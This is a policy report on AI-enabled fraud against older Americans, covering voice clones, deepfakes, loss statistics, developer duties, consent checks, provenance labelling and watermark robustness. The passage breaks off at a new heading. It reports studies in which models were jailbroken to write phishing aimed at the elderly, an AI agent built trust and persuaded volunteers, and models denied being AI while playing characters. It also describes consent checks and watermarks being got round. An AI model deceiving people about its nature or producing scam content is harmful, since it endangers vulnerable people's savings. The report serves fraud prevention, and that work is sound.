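# Preventing AI-Enabled Fraud: Proposed Measures and the Evidence for Protecting Older People

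## How AI is used in fraud and what older people lose

AI-enabled fraud uses artificial intelligence to produce or adapt the voice, image, text or identity that deceives the victim. Examples include phone calls in a copied voice, fake videos of famous people recommending investments, and ordinary-looking messages written by a language model. Most of the schemes are old. Impostors were phoning people about a grandchild's arrest or a problem at the bank long before anyone could synthesise a convincing voice. Generative AI mainly makes the impersonation cheaper and often more convincing.

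US federal fraud statistics define older people as those aged 60 and over. This group reports larger losses than any other age group, about $7.7 billion in complaints to the FBI for 2025. Governments, companies and advocates disagree about who should prevent those losses: the firms that build AI, the platforms and phone networks that carry the scams, the banks that transfer the money, the police, or older people themselves. Much of the answer depends on which parts of a scam use AI, and on how much of the money is lost to scams that use it.

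### The four stages of a scam

A criminal has to find a victim, persuade the victim, take a payment and then move the money out of reach.

Scammers find victims in broadly two ways: they advertise to everyone and wait for responses, or they research particular people before contacting them. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official who testified to the Senate in July 2026, calls a fake endorsement sent to everyone "broadcast falsity". *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) also describes how romance scammers often read a person's social media and dating profiles before making contact. AI makes both methods cheaper. Scam software sells on the dark web for as little as $20, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), and FraudGPT, a language model sold to criminals without the usual safeguards, costs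 from $200 a month to $1,700 a year. With such tools, a scammer can approach far more people and write a different message to each.

The committee also cites research in which 54% of recipients clicked a link in fully automated spear-phishing emails (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient). Emails written by human experts did equally well, while generic ones got 12%. The research measured clicks, not money lost, but it suggests that tailoring no longer needs a skilled writer. The committee adds that AI helps create over 82% of phishing emails, but this figure deserves less weight because it comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training.

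AI changes persuasion more than any other part of fraud. In investment scams, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, criminals use it to generate thousands of seemingly individual conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse the scheme. They also use it to create profiles and scripts for romance scams, and to imitate a relative's voice in "distress" calls.

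A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, typically produced by three neural networks working in sequence. A speaker encoder analyses a recording of the person, often from a video on social media, and extracts characteristics of the voice such as tone, accent and speech patterns. A text-to-speech network combines those characteristics with the scammer's script, and a vocoder turns the result into a sound wave. The scammer can therefore make a daughter's voice talk about bail or a car crash even if she has never mentioned either. According to the committee, a few seconds of audio can be enough to make a clone.

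Deepfakes are video, images or audio that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. The older method of making them uses two neural networks. One generates faces while the other classifies faces as real or generated, and the first is adjusted until the second can no longer distinguish them. Newer tools often use other techniques, including the diffusion models used in image generators.

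AI changes the payment stage much less. The FBI describes four uses of AI in fraud, all of them ways to win trust: impersonating executives by email or voice, romance and distress scams, fake job interviews, and investment schemes. Victims then send the money by ordinary means. An impostor tells the victim that an account is compromised and that the way to "protect" the savings is to wire them, mail them as cash or deposit them in a bitcoin ATM. Some callers also coach the victim on what to tell bank staff, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*).

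Criminals also move the money by conventional means, and the FBI lists no use of AI at this stage. They send it through accounts they control, through cryptocurrency, which investigators can often trace only with specialist software, and sometimes through earlier victims. The US Secret Service, which Ferraro quotes, warns that romance scammers persuade some of the people they deceive to launder funds.

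Because of this uneven spread, a safeguard in a voice-cloning product can interfere only with persuasion, and only if the scammer used that product. A bank, however, can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the voice on the phone was synthetic.

### Who sent the money

The FTC's December 2025 report to Congress includes two cases that look almost the same from the victim's point of view (FTC, 2025). In one, an older person called a number for the "Microsoft Help Desk" shown in a computer pop-up, was told the account was compromised, and followed instructions to wire $49,500 to a fraudulent account. In the other, an older person called the number in a fake email about a Norton security subscription, and the scammers took over the account and wired out $50,000 themselves. In both cases, an FBI team got the receiving bank to freeze the full sum.

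The $49,500 wire was an authorised payment fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. British sources call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The $50,000 wire was an unauthorised payment, which the account holder did not approve. The law generally gives account holders some claim to recover unauthorised payments, though the terms vary with the kind of payment. They generally have no such claim if they gave the instruction themselves, however elaborate the deception, unless a special rule creates one.

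AI can help with both kinds of fraud. A cloned voice or a fluent message may persuade a victim to reveal a password or to make a transfer. In 2025 the FBI counted about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers of this general kind, in which the criminal poses as a financial institution's support staff. But a better disguise helps most when the criminal needs the victim's cooperation, and victims who cooperate have a weaker claim to reimbursement. Those who hand over cash at the front door are in a worse position still, because the bank has no transfer to recall.

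### Three cases

Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, answered a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying. The caller said there had been a car accident and that she was in legal trouble and needed bail. Brightwell gave over $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to the house. She learned it was a scam when she spoke to her actual daughter.

Steve Beauchamp, 82, saw a video in which Elon Musk appeared to promote an investment with high returns. Within several weeks he had lost more than $690,000 of his retirement savings.

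Abigail Ruvalcaba, a 66-year-old Californian, believed she had met and fallen in love with Steve Burton, an actor in the soap opera *General Hospital*. A scammer had written to her online and sent video messages in which Burton seemed to be speaking. She sent over $81,000 from her savings, then sold her home, a condominium, far below its market value and gave the scammer most of the proceeds.

The Senate Special Committee on Aging presents AI as an established fact in all three cases. It cites a news report for each but offers no forensic analysis of any recording. The evidence for AI is stronger in Beauchamp's and Ruvalcaba's cases because they involved video. Somebody could in principle examine the video, and it is hard to see how a scammer could show a famous man saying new things without AI, or at least without some fairly skilful editing. In Brightwell's case, the only evidence for AI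 is what she heard. Her daughter's denial proves that the caller was an impostor, but not whether the voice came from software or from a person sobbing over the phone to a frightened parent. Ferraro is more careful about a similar incident from 2020, in which a Pennsylvania lawyer nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his son. He describes the voice as what the man "believed was" a clone.

It is harder to tell whether AI made the difference. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, describes complaints to the FTC from or about women who sent money to men posing as Johnny Depp. An Alabama woman in her sixties lost $350,000, and a Californian over 80 lost $200,000. Nothing in Novak's account of these cases involves AI. Impersonating a celebrity to a lonely person evidently can work without a deepfake, but nobody has data that would settle whether it works as often,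 or on as many people, as it does with one.

What is clear in all three cases is that the victims handed over the money themselves.

### The losses that reach the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 201,266 complaints from older people in 2025. They reported losing $7.748 billion, an average of about $38,500 each, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000. Complaints rose by 37% from 2024 and losses by 59%, though some accounts mistakenly give 37% as the rise in losses. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the American advocacy organisation for people over 50, correctly reports "about a 60 percent increase" in losses.

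That was also the first year the FBI tracked AI separately. It tagged 3,143 of the older people's complaints as "AI Related", with losses of $352.5 million. These made up about 1.6% of older people's complaints and 4.5% of their $7.748 billion in losses. The average loss in the tagged complaints was roughly $112,000, nearly three times the average for all older complainants. This difference may reflect the type of scam rather than the use of AI, since investment scams account for some 70% of AI-tagged losses among people of all ages and cause large losses with or without AI.

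The 4.5% figure probably leaves out a lot. The FBI defines the tag by whether the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so its analysts can apply it only where the complaint mentions AI, as the advertising trade publication PPC Land points out. A victim who still believes a cloned voice was real will not mention voice cloning. A victim who exchanged messages with a language model for three months has even less evidence of AI, since good prose does not show whether a person or a machine wrote it. In investment fraud, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million out of more than $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

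The tag can also overcount AI-enabled fraud, because it records a mention of AI rather than a finding that anyone used it. A victim may be guessing. A person who lost money on a fake platform that advertised an "AI trading robot" would also seem to meet the definition, even if the fraudsters used no AI. The undercount is very likely the larger error, but the $352.5 million is not a strict minimum. It is the amount that older people lost in cases where somebody mentioned AI. No one knows the true figure, and one year of data cannot show a trend.

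The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for all ages in 2025, about seven times the $893 million that the FBI tagged as involving AI. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so AI's share is a little over 4% in both. The federation's AI estimate therefore accounts for people who never complain, but apparently not for people who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

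Deloitte, a consulting firm, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could bring US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, so the forecast appears to cover fraud in general, with AI speeding its growth. Hiya, a call-screening company, estimated from a survey that 26% of people in the United Kingdom had received a deepfake voice call within a year, but this assumes that respondents could recognize a deepfake. None of these figures measures how much older people lose to AI-enabled fraud.

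### The losses nobody reports

The FTC keeps a separate complaint database, the Consumer Sentinel Network, which covers consumer fraud both online and offline. AARP notes that it overlaps with the FBI's, so the two totals should not be added. In 2025, older people told the FTC and its partners they had lost about $3 billion, five times as much as in 2020, but the FTC published no figures on AI. Only about 46% of the fraud reports gave an age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

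In the FTC data, a small share of reports accounts for most of the money older people reported losing. Almazora reports that, allowing for population, older people were 14% less likely than younger adults to report losing any money, and their median loss was about $900. But they were more than twice as likely to report losing over $100,000. Losses of that size made up 6% of older people's loss reports in 2025 and 70% of the dollars lost. Presumably, this is partly because people near or past retirement have more savings to lose.

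Most victims never report fraud, so the FTC tries to account for unreported losses. Its estimate for 2025 ranges from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion (Novak gives the lower end as $13.5 billion). The FTC explained its method in the December 2025 report, using figures for 2024.

The calculation rests on a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, who used customer records from nine companies the FTC had pursued to check how many of the affected customers had complained. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% had complained, compared with 6.7% where it was higher. Dividing reported losses by these rates gives an estimate of all losses. However, none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so there is no measured reporting rate for losses of that size, which made up 93% of all the money reported lost in 2024. The FTC's high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to these losses as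 well, while its low estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report.

The FTC's published inputs are enough to rebuild both ends of the range for older people:

| Loss per victim | Reported in 2024, all ages | Older people's share | Low estimate for older people | High estimate for older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 22% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
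| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 28% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 43% | $5.1 billion | $75.7 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | | $10.1 billion | $80.7 billion |

The FTC's own totals are $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, and rounding in the inputs would explain the small difference in the higher estimate. The two estimates differ only in the row for large losses. If one in four of those victims reported, the same arithmetic would give about $25 billion.

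Part of the gap between the $2.4 billion that older people reported losing in 2024 and even the low estimate comes from the FTC's method rather than from unreported losses. The FTC's calculation includes some FBI complaints that the headline figure leaves out. It also assigns ages to losses reported without one, assuming that people who leave their age blank resemble those who lost similar amounts and gave their age.

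The true figure probably lies between the two ends of this range. People who have lost their life savings have more reason to complain than people who lost $1,500, so a reporting rate of 6.7% may well be too low for them. But full reporting is not credible either, because some victims stay quiet out of shame and others do not yet know they have been defrauded. Under Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted some 8,100 people who appeared to be in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 77% of them did not know they were being scammed.

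The GAO, the audit office of Congress, has recommended that federal agencies produce a common definition of a scam and a single government-wide estimate of what scams cost. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

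## Duties on the companies that build AI

AI developers can act before a scammer contacts anyone. They can train their models to refuse fraudulent requests, monitor accounts for abuse, check that a speaker has consented before cloning their voice, and verify who their customers are. In the United States, developers largely decide for themselves how far to adopt these safeguards. Consumer groups and some researchers want the law to require them and to make companies liable for losses when their safeguards are inadequate.

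Scammers rarely build AI themselves, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), Senate testimony for the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports. In "the vast majority of cases" they use commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap. Supporters therefore argue that a duty on a fairly small number of companies could affect a very large number of scams, without requiring anything of the older people targeted.

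Developers can also see evidence of fraud that banks cannot. A bank sees a customer send $40,000 to a new payee, but not the two months of affectionate messages that led up to it. If the scammer drafted those messages with a commercial chatbot, the developer may well have the drafts, along with messages the same account wrote to thirty other people.

### Training models to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests paired with the responses they want. This works best when the request reveals its purpose. A message in which a grandchild asks for money reads the same whether a novelist, a fraud-prevention trainer or a thief asked for it.

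Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, asked six leading models for scam messages aimed at older people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied least, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request. All six models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to the products on sale now. There is little newer evidence. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, argues that mainstream chatbots still do not reliably block requests for scam content, but he relies on a 2024 benchmark and his organisation's own 2025 report.

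Heiding and Lermen also sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California (they give no minimum age). Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all. Twelve people clicked a link, which is 11% of the volunteers, or about 4.5% of the emails.

A click led only to a page explaining the study. Nobody could hand over a password or money, so the 11% is not a rate of loss. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the study cannot show that AI made the messages more persuasive. It does show that someone with no talent for writing could get a usable phishing email from a chatbot. The volunteers knew they had joined a study of emails. The researchers think this made them warier than usual, though it might equally have made an unfamiliar email seem expected. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said in an interview that he had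 recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Why friendly conversation gets through

A model trained to refuse fraudulent requests would find even fewer signs of fraud in a romance scam. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams that end in a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of trafficking into compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and spent weeks winning their trust by text. Senior staff then took over and extracted the money.

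To find out whether a language model could do the texting, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that one of the strangers was a software agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other was a person. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also gave the AI partner significantly higher scores for trust.

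The gap is large, but the study was very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one to the other. Most volunteers came from a university community, and installing a free app is a much smaller decision than investing one's savings. Still, a commercial model from early 2025 kept up a false friendship for a week, and nearly all the volunteers who became suspicious talked themselves out of it.

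The researchers then tested whether existing filters would detect such a scam. They generated 250 romance-scam conversations and ran them through three filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google that developers can add to their own services. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's flagged 18.8%, but always for the wrong reason, such as classing an affectionate joke as harassment. In the same experiment, Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which involve threats and demands for money rather than the friendly conversation typical of a romance scam.

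Each message in such a conversation is harmless by itself. The request for money comes late and usually from a human specialist, so it may never pass through the model. A perfect filter for harmful messages would therefore still miss most of the scam. OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to catch abuse, not fraud, and the researchers applied all three filters to one message at a time. They propose software that would follow a whole conversation and look for signs such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. They did not build or test this software, which would have to avoid flagging real couples who discuss their savings.

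Requiring chatbots to say that they are AI would be simpler, but it might not work. In the same study, three commercial models denied being AI every time the researchers asked them while they were playing human characters.

### Monitoring accounts

A developer can get around part of this difficulty by looking at activity across an account instead of at single messages. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily, to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from a victim's chat history, which they pasted in. Thirty also mentioned VPNs, which conceal a user's location. An account that pastes in dozens of conversations, with different people and in several languages, looks more like a business than an ordinary user seeking help with one difficult conversation, though it could be a legitimate translation business. Such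 monitoring reduces privacy, since the developer has to inspect many innocent conversations to find the fraudulent ones.

Some developers already publish reports on misuse of their models. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI described disrupting more than forty malicious networks, and a similar report from Anthropic on the misuse of Claude. OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret because it counts malicious networks, not scam accounts, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed. For a rough sense of scale, Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected scam compounds in four countries.

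Heiding and Lermen consider these voluntary efforts inconsistent and want governments to make monitoring compulsory. So far, Congress has sought information from the companies. In December 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Maggie Hassan demanded details of anti-scam measures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity (The Washington Times, 2025).

### Checking consent and identity

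Unlike chatbot developers, voice-cloning companies can require evidence that a particular person consented to the use of their voice, because every clone starts with a recording of that person.

For the March 2025 review *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports testers tried to clone a colleague's voice with six products, using publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked customers to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past that too, according to NBC Miami. Descript's check, which required the speaker to record a specific statement of consent, held up best.

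A recorded statement of consent is a good test because a scammer who has copied a clip of somebody's daughter from TikTok has no recording of her agreeing to be cloned. The obvious way to fake one is to clone her voice with a less careful company's product, so one firm's check is only as strong as its competitors' checks. This is perhaps the best argument for a legal requirement that applies to all of them. The burden on honest customers would usually be small, since someone who wants to narrate an audiobook in their own voice can read out a sentence first.

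Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify again and asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate it. By then Speechify was showing customers a script to read aloud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that this step did not establish consent, that an email address was enough to open an account, and that the product generated speech from known scam scripts, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, a company can add an apparent consent check without making it much harder to get a voice clone.

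Consumer Reports also wants companies to collect customers' card details along with their names and email addresses, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to an account. Brookman notes that Descript, despite its better consent check, required only a name, an email address or both. However, tracing requires a copy of the audio, and a scam call to one parent usually leaves no recording. Copies of the fake call in President Biden's voice were not hard to find, because thousands of New Hampshire voters received it in January 2024.

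Criminals can also buy identities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that social media profiles set up with purchased IDs cost $70 to $100. If a verified cloning account cost about the same, the expense might deter someone trying a first scam, but hardly an organisation that can take tens of thousands of dollars from one victim.

Consumer Reports also recommends watermarking audio and blocking both phrases common in scams and the voices of celebrities and politicians. How well companies carry out such steps matters more than whether they have a policy. In April 2026 Senator Hassan sent questions to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED (Biometric Update, *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*). She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams and how it stopped them from returning (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked how many unauthorised clones it had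 caught before the customer obtained the voice, and how many only afterwards. Outsiders could use those figures to begin to judge whether the checks work.

### Who would be liable

A company that sells voice clones does not bear the loss when a customer uses one to defraud an older person. Making the company liable would change that, and Heiding and Lermen favour liability for text models too.

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would give people a federal right over their voice, image and likeness. It would ban creating or hosting AI-generated replicas of people without their consent, and both those who produce the replicas and platforms that knowingly host them would be liable. It was still a bill in the summer of 2026, when the Senate Aging Committee staff recommended that Congress enact it. They argue that no federal law specifically prohibits making a voice replica to commit fraud, so prosecutors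 must rely on wire-fraud statutes that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

The bill would probably help older victims less than this suggests. It protects the person whose voice the scammer copied, so in a case like Sharon Brightwell's, her daughter might have the clearest claim, even though Brightwell lost the money. No platform hosts a phone call. The scammer is liable in theory, but families can seldom find the scammer, let alone collect damages. Much would depend on whether a court treated the cloning company as a producer of the replica when its customer had supplied the recording and the script. The bill also would not cover a romance scam in which the scammer texts as an invented person, because that involves no replica of anyone.

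The FTC could instead extend its impersonation rule, which forbids posing as a government agency or a business. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) describes a proposed extension that would also forbid impersonating individuals, such as a grandchild, and would hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud. The second part matters more here because it could apply directly to voice-cloning companies. But work on the extension had evidently stalled by August 2025, when Consumer Reports asked the FTC to "recommence" it, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*. The federation's 2026 complaint against Speechify relies on state laws and the FTC Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which also suggests that the extension was not yet in force.

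The FTC has become less willing to hold suppliers responsible. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate unlimited customer reviews with invented details, but it set aside its order in December 2025. According to a law firm's analysis that Winters cites, the decision limits liability for supplying the means of deception, and the FTC made it to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan.

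A reasonable argument for the FTC's position is that almost any writing tool can produce a false review, and a supplier that must answer for everything its customers might do will restrict honest customers too. Consumer Reports replied in the Rytr case that the product had no reasonable use except fraud. That objection would not apply to voice cloning, which people use for audio editing, film dubbing and narration. A case against a voice-cloning company would have to rest on its weak safeguards rather than on its selling the technology.

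The federation's complaint takes that approach, arguing that Speechify's lack of identity checks is unfair because it causes substantial harm that victims cannot reasonably avoid. A person who answers a fake call has never dealt with Speechify. The complaint also calls it deceptive to present an ineffective check as a real one.

Speechify might invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The federation answers that Speechify generates the audio itself and is therefore at least partly responsible for it. That argument seems stronger against a cloning company than against a website that merely hosts a recording, although the customer chooses the words and supplies the voice.

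Liability would also be hard to prove, because a victim would need to show which product the scammer used, and many victims cannot even show that the scammer used AI.

### Open-weight models and criminal tools

These duties can bind only companies that the law can find. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusal training, and run it on their own computer, where no developer can monitor or close their account. Criminals can also subscribe to tools such as FraudGPT. According to Senate Aging Committee staff, the police struggle to shut such services down because the sellers take payment in cryptocurrency, operate through the anonymising network Tor, and rent servers from companies that deliberately ignore court orders. Real-time voice cloning is also within reach of people with "limited technical and financial means", according to security researchers at NCC Group quoted in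 Hassan's letter. Strict duties on commercial developers might therefore move fraud to tools that the duties do not cover.

Supporters can reply that criminals had these alternatives and mostly did not use them. All 34 of the insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues used ChatGPT, even though most needed a VPN to reach it. Their bosses strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. The prospect of being watched therefore does affect which tools criminals choose, but it did not make them give up AI. They chose a product where they felt safer, and they could presumably switch again if OpenAI monitored them more closely, since translating a love letter does not require the best model on the market.

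Safeguards that raise the cost of using AI might still help a little. Insiders said that cost was the main barrier to automating the whole scam, since trafficked workers were cheaper than paying for access to a model. But safeguards would have to raise costs a lot to offset what AI saves scammers on some tasks. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing email from $4.60 to 12 cents. If safeguards made that email four times as expensive, it would cost 48 cents, still about a tenth of the old price.

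The effect would also differ between criminals. Someone working alone with a TikTok clip of the victim's nephew and a $19 subscription may well give up at a consent check, which would spare some families a convincing fake emergency call. The syndicates behind romance and investment scams employ AI specialists who can install an open-weight model, and they can also go back to having people write the messages.

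## Labelling AI content and proving where it came from

Safeguards in AI products will not stop every fake, so another group of proposals deals with fakes after they are made. Supporters of provenance want each file to carry proof of its origin that software can check, so that people don't have to judge by eye or ear whether a video is real.

Supporters' best argument for provenance tools is that checking content for visible flaws is becoming less useful. Ferraro still advises people to watch for distorted hands, mismatched earrings and lagging video, but newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Making a picture more realistic does not make its digital signature easier to forge. Ferraro told the Senate committee that wider use of provenance and detection tools "could help American seniors tell facts from fakes". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency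 obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also list fraud and impersonation among the risks that labelling should reduce.

### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is signed information, attached to a file, that records where the file came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. Many products show this information to users as "Content Credentials".

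Suppose a bank films a video for its customers. A camera that supports the standard writes a short record of the device and the time of capture. It also calculates a hash of the video, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel does. The camera then signs the record and the hash with a secret key stored in its hardware. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the key to the manufacturer. An AI video generator can follow the same steps, except that it records that a model made the video.

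Editing changes the pixels, so the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard therefore writes a new record that lists the edits and includes the earlier record. It then signs the new record together with a hash of the edited version. When somebody opens the finished video, their software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificates on a list of trusted issuers. The check fails if anyone altered the video after the last signature.

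If the record is missing, however, there is nothing to check. This often happens by accident, because the data can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes. Screenshots don't preserve the data either.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. For example, a camera that signs its recordings will add a valid signature to footage of a deepfake playing on a screen.

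### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, so it remains when somebody deletes the attached data. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels that encode a pattern of bits, and another network reads the pattern back. Developers typically train the two networks together, cropping, shrinking and compressing the images before the second network reads them, so that the pattern survives ordinary handling. Audio watermarks work similarly, adding a faint sound that the speech masks.

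A watermark detector has to tolerate some damage without finding watermarks that are not there. Suppose it reads 64 bits from a recording and compares them with a particular voice generator's pattern. In an unmarked recording, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 32 will match. If the detector requires at least 52 matches, an unmarked recording will pass by chance only about once in 4.4 million times, assuming the bits are independent. A marked recording will still pass with up to 12 damaged bits.

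A watermark detector can find only the watermarks it was built to read. If Google's detector finds nothing in a recording, the speaker may be human, or another company's AI product may have generated the voice.

### Detection software

Deepfake detection software can catch fakes that carry no mark, which may include those made with criminals' own tools. Developers train a classifier on many real and fake recordings, and it learns statistical differences between them, such as unusual frequencies or lip movements that do not quite match the sound. The software gives each new file a score, and its operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

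But a detector's result is a guess, and it tends to be worse for fakes unlike those in the training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so these figures may not describe current products.

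Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Imagine that a phone company screens 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine callers:

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 100 | 95 |
| Genuine voice | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only about one alarm in 22 would be correct. After a few false warnings about real relatives, a person would probably start to ignore the alarms. If the company cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without missing more clones, about half the alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any system that screens everybody's calls to find a few criminals has this problem.

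### Legal duties in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the marks. It requires deployers, the businesses and other professional users of those systems, to tell viewers or listeners when content is a deepfake. The European Commission says people must be able to notice this label without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough.

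The Commission also expects deployers to consider who will see the content. If older people are likely to see a video and think it is real, it may count as a deepfake even if other viewers would recognise it as artificial. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duty to mark AI output until 2 December 2026 for providers of systems already on the market. It did not delay the duty to label deepfakes.

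A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply, and those that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply. By 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories (European Commission, 2026), including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. The code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient, as Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains. The main layers are signed data and a watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed data.

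Companies that sign the code's section for providers must also offer a free detector and forbid their users from intentionally removing the marks. Someone checking a suspicious video now has to try each company's detector. The code requires these companies to adopt a shared method by 2 February 2027 that would identify the right detector or send the query to it automatically. IPTC adds that no existing technique is at once effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, the four qualities the AI Act requires.

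California also delayed the start of its AI Transparency Act, from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The first phase applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that these services must put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and provide a free public detector. They must also offer users a visible label, but it is optional, so a scammer can decline it.

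The EU's Article 50 places no duties on platforms that only distribute other people's AI content, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. By contrast, from 1 January 2027 California will require large online platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. Further obligations follow in 2028.

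### Whether labels and watermarks survive

Whether viewers see a label depends largely on the platform where a file is posted, because platforms usually compress and re-save files before anyone sees them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials attached, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people were likely to look. In the same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of the 516 pieces of AI-generated content it had posted on them.

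The Post tested only one video, but Indicator's much larger test had similar results. Both tests took place before the EU and Californian duties began, so platforms may do better now.

Watermarks can still work when a platform strips attached data, but they can be damaged. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine audio watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of attack, including signal processing, physical distortion and processing by other AI models. None survived every attack. Watermarks are likely to be hard to preserve in phone audio, because a traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Mobile networks also compress speech by discarding details that listeners will not miss, which are a natural place to hide a watermark.

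Deliberate removal is harder for watermarks to withstand. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes a tool that removes image watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works. After the tool was used, even the most resistant scheme tested was detected only 43% of the time. Watermarks may therefore help catch scammers who do not try to remove them, but they are unreliable against those who do.

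None of these studies measured fraud losses, so they cannot show how much money labels save older people. The best available substitute is to trace particular scams and identify where a label could change the outcome.

### A deepfake advertisement

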